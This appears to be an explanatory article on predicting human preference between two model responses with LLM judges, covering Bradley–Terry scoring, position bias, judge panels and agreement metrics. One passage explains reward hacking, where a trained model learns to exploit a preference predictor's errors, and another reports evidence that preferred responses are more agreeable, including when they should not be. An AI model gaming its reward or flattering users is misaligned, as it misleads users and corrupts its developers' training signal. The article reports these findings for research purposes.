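# Predicting Human Preference Between Two Model Responses with LLM Judges

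## The task: predicting which of two responses a person prefers

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond to the same prompt in many ways, and most everyday prompts have no answer key. To compare two responses, developers commonly show both to a person, the rater, and record which one the rater chooses. This choice is called a vote, and the prompt with its two responses, A and B, is called a comparison. Preference prediction means guessing the vote without asking the rater. Since 2023 the usual tool has been a second language model, the LLM judge, which takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a verdict.

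### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented comparison, the prompt is "Is 2100 a leap year?" Response A is one line: "No, 2100 is not a leap year." Response B is 250 words long, with three headings, a list of steps, a table of upcoming leap years and a conclusion in bold that 2100 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4. Response A is correct, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and 2100 is not.

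The rater sees the prompt and the two responses, usually without the names of the models that wrote them. On Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, the rater writes the prompt, reads two anonymous responses and votes, and only then learns which models wrote them (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, version of November 20, 2026). The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes four possible votes: A, B, "tie" and "both are bad". Some other collections allow a tie but not "both are bad", and others don't allow ties at all. A rater might vote for B because they half remember that every fourth year is a leap year and find A's one-line answer curt.

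The judge receives the same texts, plus an instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which established the method, uses a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider correctness and helpfulness. Such wording affects the verdict. The judge doesn't see the rater's vote and usually gets no information about the rater. If the judge picks A and the rater voted B, the prediction is wrong, even though the judge is right about the calendar. The share of comparisons in which the verdict matches the vote is called the agreement rate, or accuracy.

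### Why anyone wants the prediction

Human votes are slow and expensive. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports average pay of $25 an hour and an average of 12 minutes per comparison for its 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. That is $5 per comparison, though the money also paid for written reasons on five criteria, and a bare vote takes less time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $12 per 1,000 judgments and roughly two seconds per judgment. At those rates, 10,000 comparisons would cost $50,000 and take 2,000 hours with human voters, or about $120 and five and a half hours with GPT-6 Astra. JEV, a service that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, lowered the price to about four cents per 1,000 judgments. Arena's voters are unpaid, as LMArena has pointed out, but they choose their own prompts,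 so a developer can't simply have them vote on a particular set.

Two of the main uses of predicted votes are ranking models and helping developers choose between versions of their own model. *DSArena* (2026), a study of AI agents for data science, built a leaderboard from 2,038 human votes, then had three LLM judges vote on 500 of the same comparisons and built a separate leaderboard from each judge's votes. Arena's *FAQ* describes companies testing many variants before a release, some of them on the site under codenames. A judge can do a first round of this screening before the public votes.

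Predicting preferences has its largest consequences in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, receives a score and learns to write responses that score well. In mathematics and code, the score can come from checking the answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that general conversation has no such check. Training there still depends on a learned predictor of human preference, and the model learns the predictor's errors. If the predictor overrates headings, the model learns to write headings, which researchers call reward hacking.

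### Three kinds of predictor

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses. It normally reads both responses together and can explain its verdict. A new instruction is enough to make it judge by a different criterion, and it can be used before any human preference votes have been collected.

A reward model needs a large number of votes, from which it learns to give each response a single number. The response with the higher number is the predicted preference. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers copy a language model, replace its final layers with one that outputs a number, and train the result on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Because the standard design scores each response on its own, the order of the two cannot affect the result. Reward models and LLM judges overlap. *JudgeBench*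 (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge's preferences can also serve as the training signal, which makes the judge a reward model that outputs text.

A fixed-feature metric is much simpler. Its designer picks properties in advance, such as length and number of headings, and gives them the same weights in every comparison. A metric that awards one point per 100 words and half a point per heading gives the long leap-year answer, B, 4 points and the one-line answer less than a tenth of a point. It correctly predicts that this rater prefers B. It would also predict B if the long answer had the calendar right and the short one wrong, since neither weight depends on what the words mean. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a response shares with a reference text, but Li and colleagues observe that an open-ended prompt often has no single reference to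 match.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models and leaderboards rest on the same formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and turns the gap between two strengths into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every strength doesn't change the probabilities.

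A reward model assigns a strength, or score, to each response. If it scores the one-line answer 0.4 and the long answer 1.4, it predicts a vote for B with a probability of 73%. In training, each vote adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(s_rejected − s_chosen)), which is small when the chosen response has the higher score. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater votes B and 1.31 if the rater votes A. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over all votes.

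A leaderboard assigns one strength to each model as a whole, fitted to votes on many prompts. Leaderboards often stretch the scale, as chess ratings do, so that a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points. The top two models in *DSArena* are 133 points apart, so the leader has about a 68% chance of winning a given vote between them (odds of about 2.15 to 1).

The formula can describe real votes well. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the predicted probabilities with votes held out of training. The match was very good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness votes, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes was slightly under-confident. But the basic formula does not allow for ties, and a single score per response cannot distinguish an answer that everyone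 finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike. Wang and colleagues object to the single score because raters disagree systematically, and they predict a distribution of scores instead.

### Preference, correctness, rubrics and the user's good

The leap-year rater preferred a wrong answer, so preference doesn't always follow correctness. PRIMEAPE offers some evidence of how often correctness affects the choice, because its annotators judged truthfulness and overall quality separately. They called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of judgments and a tie on overall quality in only 13.8%. So in at least 58% of comparisons, the annotator preferred one response overall without finding it more truthful than the other. The rate of truthfulness ties varied widely with the annotators and the material, from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Raters also miss errors they could have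 caught. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

Meeting a rubric is also different from being preferred. A rubric is a list of criteria that someone writes before seeing the responses, and the grader checks each response against it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that language models now grade health answers against criteria written by experts. For the leap-year prompt, a rubric might give one point for the right answer and one for the rule about 400. Response A would earn one point and response B none, whatever the rater thought of them, because the rubric reflects the expert's priorities, which the rater may not share.

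The preferred response is also not always the one that is good for the user. If the prompt had been "2100 is a leap year, right?", response B would have had the added appeal of agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three language models as graders to look for this pattern in votes from Arena and from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. All three rated the preferred responses as more agreeable than the rejected ones in every dataset. They differed more on which responses agreed when they should not have, with one flagging 42.1% of responses and another 30.6%. The preference for agreeable responses therefore looks solid, but its size depends on the grader.

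A judge that predicts votes well has to reproduce all of this, including the votes for wrong or flattering answers. That makes it suitable for forecasting what users will choose, but risky to use for deciding what a model should learn.

### Test sets that hold no votes

Many published scores for LLM judges come from test sets whose labels don't come from human votes. The clearest case is JudgeBench, which labels responses by whether they are correct. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones, which gave 350 comparisons in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They avoided human votes, arguing that on hard questions people tend to prefer the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible.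 In 2024 many strong models did little better than guessing on this test. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on it, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026).

That high score is for spotting the correct answer, which is a different task from predicting the answer people prefer. Subramanian also tested two other judges on JudgeBench and on 313 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, the question set of the 2023 paper. On JudgeBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%. On the human votes, they scored 82.6% and 83.1%, a difference of about two comparisons. GPT-5.6 was therefore much better at spotting the correct answer but only slightly better at predicting which answer people had picked.

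RewardBench's four main sections hold 2,985 comparisons in which the "chosen" response is one that the researchers verified or constructed to be better, such as working code paired with a buggy version of the same code. Recorded human choices are mostly in a fifth section, Prior Sets, which Lambert and colleagues gave half weight, partly because of noise. The top open model on their 2024 leaderboard scored 97.3 on the reasoning section and 74.3 on Prior Sets. For the successor, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose only accuracy-based tests because they considered pairwise preferences too subjective a target. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) has separate sets for human preference and verifiable correctness, and the human-preference set is the one relevant to predicting votes.

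### Where the votes come from

Arena is the best-known source of human preference votes. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards its rankings. Arena's *How It Works* asks voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", so each voter applies their own standard.

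PRISM links each judgment to a profile of the person who made it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds, their values and the behaviour they want from AI, then recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models. The participants rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100, so researchers who need a choice between two responses have to derive it from the ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, uses the data because few other datasets link people's choices to their profiles.

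Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons come from paid crowdworkers who chatted with the company's models and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and they dropped the weakest preferences, so the data contain no ties. In the harmlessness conversations, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so anyone testing whether a judge can pick the better response must first reverse those votes.

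## How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

In the leap-year comparison, the rater voted for the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one. A developer who wants a judge to predict that vote has to write an instruction, order the two responses and decide how to turn the judge's output into a verdict, and any of these choices can change the result.

### One judgment, step by step

The software first fills in a template. A short one could begin like this:

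> Two assistants answered the same question. Predict which answer the person who asked it would choose. Consider whether each answer is correct, whether it covers what the person asked, and how easy it is to read. Ignore the order of the answers. Give your reasons in two or three sentences, then end with a line containing only "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".

The question and the two answers follow under separate headings. The letters belong to the positions, so whichever answer comes first is A.

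The instruction defines the judge's task. Here it asks which answer the person would choose, so a judge could notice the calendar error and still pick the long answer. If the instruction asked which answer is more accurate, picking the long one would be a mistake. Rewording the instruction can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same ten comparisons under two equivalent prompts, many times each. Across the 20 pairings of model and comparison, the majority verdict differed between prompts in 5.

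Next, the judge writes its reasons, if the prompt asks for any. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so reasons can change the label only if they come before it. Reasoning first can help the judge catch factual errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, 6 with step-by-step reasoning, and 3 with a correct solution in the prompt.

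Finally, a program searches the output for the verdict line and reads the label. This fails if the judge writes "both have merits" and stops, or reaches its length limit before the verdict line. In 2023, up to 3.8% of a judge's outputs had the wrong format. Failures are now rarer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found them in fewer than 0.1% of outputs on a task with three one-word labels, and 21 of the 28 failures came from one model. Kohli's software replaced each failed output with an arbitrary label.

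The rule for handling unreadable verdicts affects the agreement rate. Suppose a judge gives 950 readable verdicts on 1,000 comparisons, and 760 of them match the human votes. Dropping the 50 unreadable verdicts gives 80% agreement, counting them as wrong gives 76%, and replacing them with coin flips gives about 78.5%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the handling of unreadable output as part of a judge's reliability, alongside its accuracy.

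### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

A developer can also have the judge score each response separately from 1 to 10, then subtract one score from the other. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. With 20 models, the judge gives 20 scores per prompt, while comparing every pair directly would take 190 comparisons.

The two methods can pick different winners, partly because scores are coarse. If both leap-year answers get an 8, subtraction gives a tie, while a direct comparison may still produce a winner. Yagubyan tested this on 29 pairs of responses deliberately close in quality. The average scores of the two sides differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The same judges still chose winners when comparing the responses directly. On pairs this close, a one-point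 lead or a single direct verdict is weak evidence of a real difference.

Each response can also change how the other looks. A judge that scores the answers separately might miss the error in the long leap-year answer and give it a 9, then give the correct but curt answer a 7. When the judge reads both together, the contradiction is obvious, and it may check the rule and pick the short answer. But the comparison can also favor the wrong answer, if the long one's table and headings make the correct single line look thin.

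Direct comparisons can form loops, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Fixed scores can't, because if X scores above Y and Y above Z, X must also score above Z. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found loops in the verdicts of small open models, and some models produced far more loops than others.

Whether direct comparison or separate scoring predicts votes better seems to depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested both methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using MT-Bench comparisons where the human raters were unanimous. At its best, GPT-4o reached 87.3% accuracy with direct comparison and 83.6% with separate scores. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did slightly better with separate scores, at 81.5% against 80.0%. It did best, at 82.6%, when it read both responses together and gave each a score. Wang, Zhang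 and Choi suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of seeing both responses.

### Position bias and judging both orders

A judge with position bias prefers a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in both orders for only 65% of pairs of very similar answers, and most judges in that test leaned towards the first answer. The cause was unclear, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* suggests it may be the training data, or the fact that these models process text from left to right and so process the first response before the second. Telling the judge to ignore the order isn't enough. Kohli's prompt for direct comparisons warned against position bias, but all nine judges still leaned towards A.

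The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. In an invented run on the leap-year comparison, the judge gives the short answer a 60% chance of being preferred when it comes first, but gives the long answer an 80% chance when the long answer comes first. The judge picks the first response both times, so its verdict changes with the order.

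One way to handle the flip is to call it a tie, as the 2023 paper did. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, describes this rule and reports that order swapping is also common when developers use judges to produce training data. Another way is to average the probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of the short answer when it comes first, and p₂ is the probability of the long answer when that comes first, then

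P(short answer) = ½ × (p₁ + 1 − p₂)

Here that is ½ × (0.60 + 0.20) = 40%, so the verdict is the long answer, which matches the rater's vote. The developer can instead discard the comparison because the judge's verdict is unstable.

These rules can give the same judge very different agreement rates. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, none with a tied vote. It gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 pairs and matches the vote on 68 of those. On the 20 pairs where the verdict flips, averaging picks the response that won the vote 12 times.

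| Treatment of the 20 flips | Matches | Comparisons counted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, scored as wrong | 68 | 100 | 68% |
| Tie, scored as half right | 78 | 100 | 78% |
| Average the probabilities | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Discard | 68 | 80 | 85% |

Discarding flips looks best because it removes the comparisons that are hardest for the judge. A developer who reports 85% should also report that the judge gave no verdict on a fifth of the comparisons. If raters can vote for a tie, the tie rule looks better than it does here, since some of the flips will be on pairs that people also rated equal.

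Averaging the judge's probabilities over both presentation orders keeps every comparison, but it doesn't always produce a preference. If a judge gives 90% to whichever response comes first, each response averages 50%.

An option that uses less compute is to run the judge once per comparison and randomize the order of the responses. Over thousands of comparisons, position bias should favor each model about equally often, so it distorts a leaderboard less, but any single verdict may still be due to position.

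### Reading the label probabilities

The averages above need probabilities, but a label like "Verdict: A" looks the same whether the judge was almost certain or nearly undecided. Before writing the label, however, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can read these probabilities if the provider gives access to them. If A has 54%, B has 36% and all other tokens share 10%, rescaling A and B to total 100% gives A 60% and B 40%.

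When the judge chooses between two labels and sees the responses in only one order, using the label probabilities doesn't change the winner, because the likelier label wins either way. The probabilities matter when software combines results from both orders, or when the judge gives scores. Suppose 8 is the likeliest score for both responses, with a probability of 60%. The first response has a 30% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of a 7, while the second has a 10% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 7. The likeliest scores tie at 8, but the averages are 8.2 and 7.8, so the first response wins.

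Wang, Zhang and Choi tested how much this helps. The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was built for judging. Each judge used three methods: scoring responses separately, scoring them together, and naming a winner directly. It used each method with and without first writing a brief explanation. When two responses appeared in the same prompt, the judge saw them in both orders. The test sets were RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons with unanimous human votes. Judges earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

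The average of the distribution beat the most likely label in 92 of 120 cases. The gain was largest where the most likely scores often tied. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each RewardBench response separately without giving an explanation, the two responses' most likely scores tied in 35% of comparisons. Using the average instead raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Written reasoning often made the scores worse. When the software averaged over the possible scores, scoring judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, fell from 79.3% to 72.7% when it wrote an explanation first. Wang, Zhang and Choi think this happens because reasoning narrows the distribution of scores. Before the judge writes anything, its probability may be split between a 7 and an 8. Once it has written that a response is "clear but incomplete", nearly all the probability lands on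 the score that fits. They found that when GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

Reasoning did help when the judge named the better response. Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o was the exception on RewardBench, where it did better without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%), but it did better with reasoning on the human votes in MT-Bench (87.3% against 85.9%). The study therefore supports keeping the probabilities, and skipping the explanation when the judge gives scores but not when it compares responses directly. The judges were models from 2024 writing a few sentences, and today's models may behave differently when they reason at length.

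### Asking the same judge repeatedly

A developer who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by running the judge many times and counting the verdicts. The verdicts can differ between runs because models normally pick each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that this variation is by design, even though it makes a judge inconsistent.

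Yagubyan asked each of two judges for 50 verdicts on each of 29 close pairs, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. It averaged 13.6%, but most pairs were far more stable, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20%. The order of the responses also varied at random between trials, so some of these flips may be due to position bias. At a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from rounding and how the provider's servers batch requests.

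A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable, but it helps less when the runs are closely split. If each run has an 80% chance of giving the judge's usual verdict, a majority of three gives it 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. If the chance is 55%, a majority of eleven gives it only 63% of the time. In the study, averaged across all pairs, one run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs reached 90% and eleven reached 95%. For the 15 pairs with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. The abstract recommends 15 runs for such pairs but doesn't mention that this meets only the 90% target.

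Yagubyan measures against the judge's own majority verdict over 50 runs, not a human vote. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on the verdict but doesn't correct the judge's biases. If a judge overrates headings, that preference will show more clearly in 50 runs than in one.

### Why panels gain less than expected

Different models might have different biases, so developers also combine the votes of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

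Kohli measured where real panels fall between these extremes. The calculation starts with φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of k judges is then worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli ran nine models from seven developers as judges on 1,000 RewardBench comparisons and found a correlation (φ) of 0.44 between them. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.3.

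The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of the comparisons, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority should have been right on 99.5%. These figures mostly measure how often judges find the better response, not how well they predict votes, and a developer needs some labelled data to know which judge is best. Still, a panel is poor value if it costs nine times as much as its best judge and is less accurate.

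Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop their errors from overlapping. On a separate task, classifying how two sentences relate, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on that task raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. People's errors overlapped less, and Kohli estimates that human panels on these tasks have roughly twice as many effective votes as the models.

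### Weighting judges by reliability

Some panels have a different problem, which is that a few members are much worse than the rest. Reliability weights reduce their influence. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge, γ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

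If model i is one point stronger, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with a γ of 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. The second judge's verdicts are therefore weak evidence of which model is stronger.

The method needs no human votes. It fits the strengths and the weights together by choosing the values that make the whole set of verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts follow the common ranking and a low one if they look random. In simulations, weighting all judges equally produced biased strengths, and adding more comparisons shrank the error bars around the wrong values.

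On Arena conversations judged by ten models, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. This improves the leaderboard, but a ranking of 20 models can be nearly perfect even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

Qian and colleagues use a similar weight but fit it to the judges' probabilities, after averaging both orders. Judges with fewer loops in their verdicts received more weight and also tended to agree better with human scores. The gain from weighting was modest. On a set of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 49.4 to 50.5, where 100 is perfect. Qian and colleagues also warn that if most of the judges consistently prefer longer responses, the method will treat that preference as reliable.

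A single weight also can't describe a judge that is good at some things and bad at others. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a coding question, one terse and correct, the other polished with a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct answer, and two general judges prefer the polished one. Pooling the three gives the correct answer a 31% chance of winning, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong result look more certain. The paper's model adds a second term for systematic disagreement, so judges can differ in taste as well as reliability. On Arena data, it predicted 65% of the panel's held-out judgments, compared with 58% for a model with one weight per judge. On another dataset, the gain was only one percentage point.

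None of these weights directly discounts judges for making the same mistakes. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by accuracy, the panel stayed at 92.7%. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a method that also estimates how strongly each pair of judges is linked and gives less weight to agreement between linked judges. With ten judges, the method was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a weighted vote at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. Those tasks involve giving each item one of two labels rather than choosing between two responses, so the gain may not carry over to predicting votes.

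## How agreement between a judge and people is calculated

To test a judge, a developer takes comparisons that people have already voted on, collects the judge's verdicts on them, and counts how many match the people's votes. Several formulas turn those counts into a score, and the choice of formula can change which of two judges scores higher.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 prompts. People prefer X in 80 comparisons, and the judge also picks X in 80, but not exactly the same 80.

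| | Judge picks X | Judge picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer X | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| People prefer Y | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The verdict matches the vote in 67 + 7 = 74 comparisons, so the agreement rate is 74%. But a program that always answers "X" would reach 80%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the matches that would occur if the verdicts had nothing to do with the votes:

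kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If the judge picked X in a random 80 comparisons, the judge and people would both pick X in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons and both pick Y in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so pₑ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19, which means the judge's agreement with people is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The program that always answers "X" gets a kappa of 0 because its 80% agreement equals the rate expected by chance.

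If people and the judge had each picked X and Y equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the judge agrees with people, so judges with the same agreement rate may have a kappa of 0.19 on one dataset and 0.48 on another.

### When kappa adds nothing

The labels in this example are the models' names. Most preference datasets use positions instead, A and B, and assign the responses to them at random. About half the votes then go to A. If the judge picks A in a share q of comparisons, chance agreement is

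pₑ = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. With no ties, this gives

kappa = 2 × agreement rate − 1

If chance agreement is fixed at 50%, an agreement rate of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48, and 90% gives 0.80. Kappa then ranks judges in the same order as the agreement rate and adds no information.

The 100 comparisons above give a kappa of 0.19 when the labels are X and Y, and about 0.48 when the labels are randomly assigned positions. The lower figure compares the judge with someone who knows how often each model wins, the higher one with a coin flip. Anyone who reports a kappa needs to state which labels they used.

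*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on RewardBench, which has no ties, and randomized the order of the responses. GPT-5.4 had an agreement rate of 94.0% and a kappa of 0.879, which is almost exactly the kappa the formula predicts. For all 21 judges, the prediction is within 0.05 of the reported kappa. The software usually used to load this test set puts every preferred response in position A. With that arrangement every judge's kappa is 0, because the agreement rate and the chance rate both equal the share of comparisons in which the judge answers A.

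### Scores for uneven labels

Macro-F1 gives a rare label the same weight as a common one. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that label that match the vote, and recall is the share of votes for that label that the judge predicted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all labels. For model X, precision and recall are both 67/80, so F1 is 0.84. For model Y, both are 7/20, so F1 is 0.35. The average is 0.59, which is lower than the 74% agreement rate because macro-F1 gives both labels equal weight and the judge misses most of the comparisons in which people preferred Y.

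Studies of judges also use balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over the labels, and Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement falls when one label dominates. All five scores appear below for the judge and for the program that always answers "X".

| Score | Judge | Always "X" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 74% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0 |
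| Macro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 for judges of search results because kappa falls toward zero in groups where nearly every document has the same label. AC1 avoids this problem, but in the table it ranks the program that reads nothing above the judge, just as the agreement rate does.

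*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose judges. It argues that guessing the majority label inflates accuracy and that kappa can fall sharply when one label is rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw agreement rate next to kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judges from the effects of one label being much more common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and also works with more than two raters. With two raters and unordered labels, it is nearly the same as kappa.

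None of these five scores is enough on its own when the labels are uneven. A reader can calculate all of them from the four counts in the first table.

### What happens to ties

Ties can change a judge's score more than the choice of formula does. Suppose people vote on 100 comparisons and call 20 of them ties, and the judge may also answer "tie".

| Person's vote | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie |
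|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 votes) | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| B (40 votes) | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| Tie (20 votes) | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The same verdicts can give an agreement rate anywhere from 64% to 83%.

| Treatment of ties | Points | Comparisons counted | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "tie" as a third label | 64 | 100 | 64% | 0.42 |
| Drop tied votes, count the judge's other ties as wrong | 60 | 80 | 75% | 0.55 |
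| Drop every comparison with a tie on either side | 60 | 72 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Give half a point if only one side says "tie" | 76 | 100 | 76% | 0.51 |

(The last kappa uses half points for chance agreement as well.)

An agreement rate that includes ties therefore can't be compared with one that leaves them out. Like discarding flipped verdicts, dropping ties removes many of the hardest comparisons. It also raises the agreement expected from guessing between A and B, from 40% of the votes here when ties count as a third label to 50% when they are dropped. With three labels, a judge that never answers "tie" can't score above 80%, however well it predicts the other votes. Its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.67, because its F1 for ties is 0.

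How ties are handled affects a large part of the Arena data. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) removed ties and "both bad" votes from a public release of votes, which reduced the number of comparisons by 27%, from 92,488 to 67,617. Their judges could still answer "tie". They kept those verdicts as a third label when calculating kappa, where they could never match a remaining vote, and counted each one as half a win for each model when ranking models.

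This makes their kappas lower than a reader used to two-label data would expect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 and answered "tie" 15% of the time. If the votes were split evenly between the two positions, chance agreement was about 43%, and the judge matched about 60% of all votes and about 70% of those where it picked a winner.

### Log loss and calibration

The agreement rate ignores the judge's label probabilities. Log loss uses them:

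log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of comparisons, and pᵢ is the probability that the judge gave to the label the person chose in comparison i. The logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better. If the judge gave the person's choice a probability of 90%, the loss on that comparison is 0.11. At 60% it is 0.51, and at 10% it is 2.30. When there are no ties, this is the same loss that developers use to train reward models.

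Suppose two judges each pick the right response in 70 of 100 comparisons. One always gives its choice a probability of 70%, and the other always gives 99%. They have the same agreement rate, but their log losses are 0.61 and 1.39. A judge that always answered 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, which is better than the overconfident judge's, even though the overconfident judge is right much more often.

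Ties also affect log loss, because a judge that gives each of three labels a probability of one third gets a log loss of 1.10. In *LoRA-LiteE*, Yang, Tao and Fan (2024) trained open models to predict Arena votes, including ties. A version of Llama-3-8B had a higher accuracy than a version of Gemma-2-9B (75.1% against 72.3%) but a worse log loss (1.35 against 1.27), and both losses were worse than the 1.10 from equal probabilities. The accuracies are surprisingly high for votes of this kind, so the results are more useful for showing how accuracy and log loss can diverge than how well such models predict.

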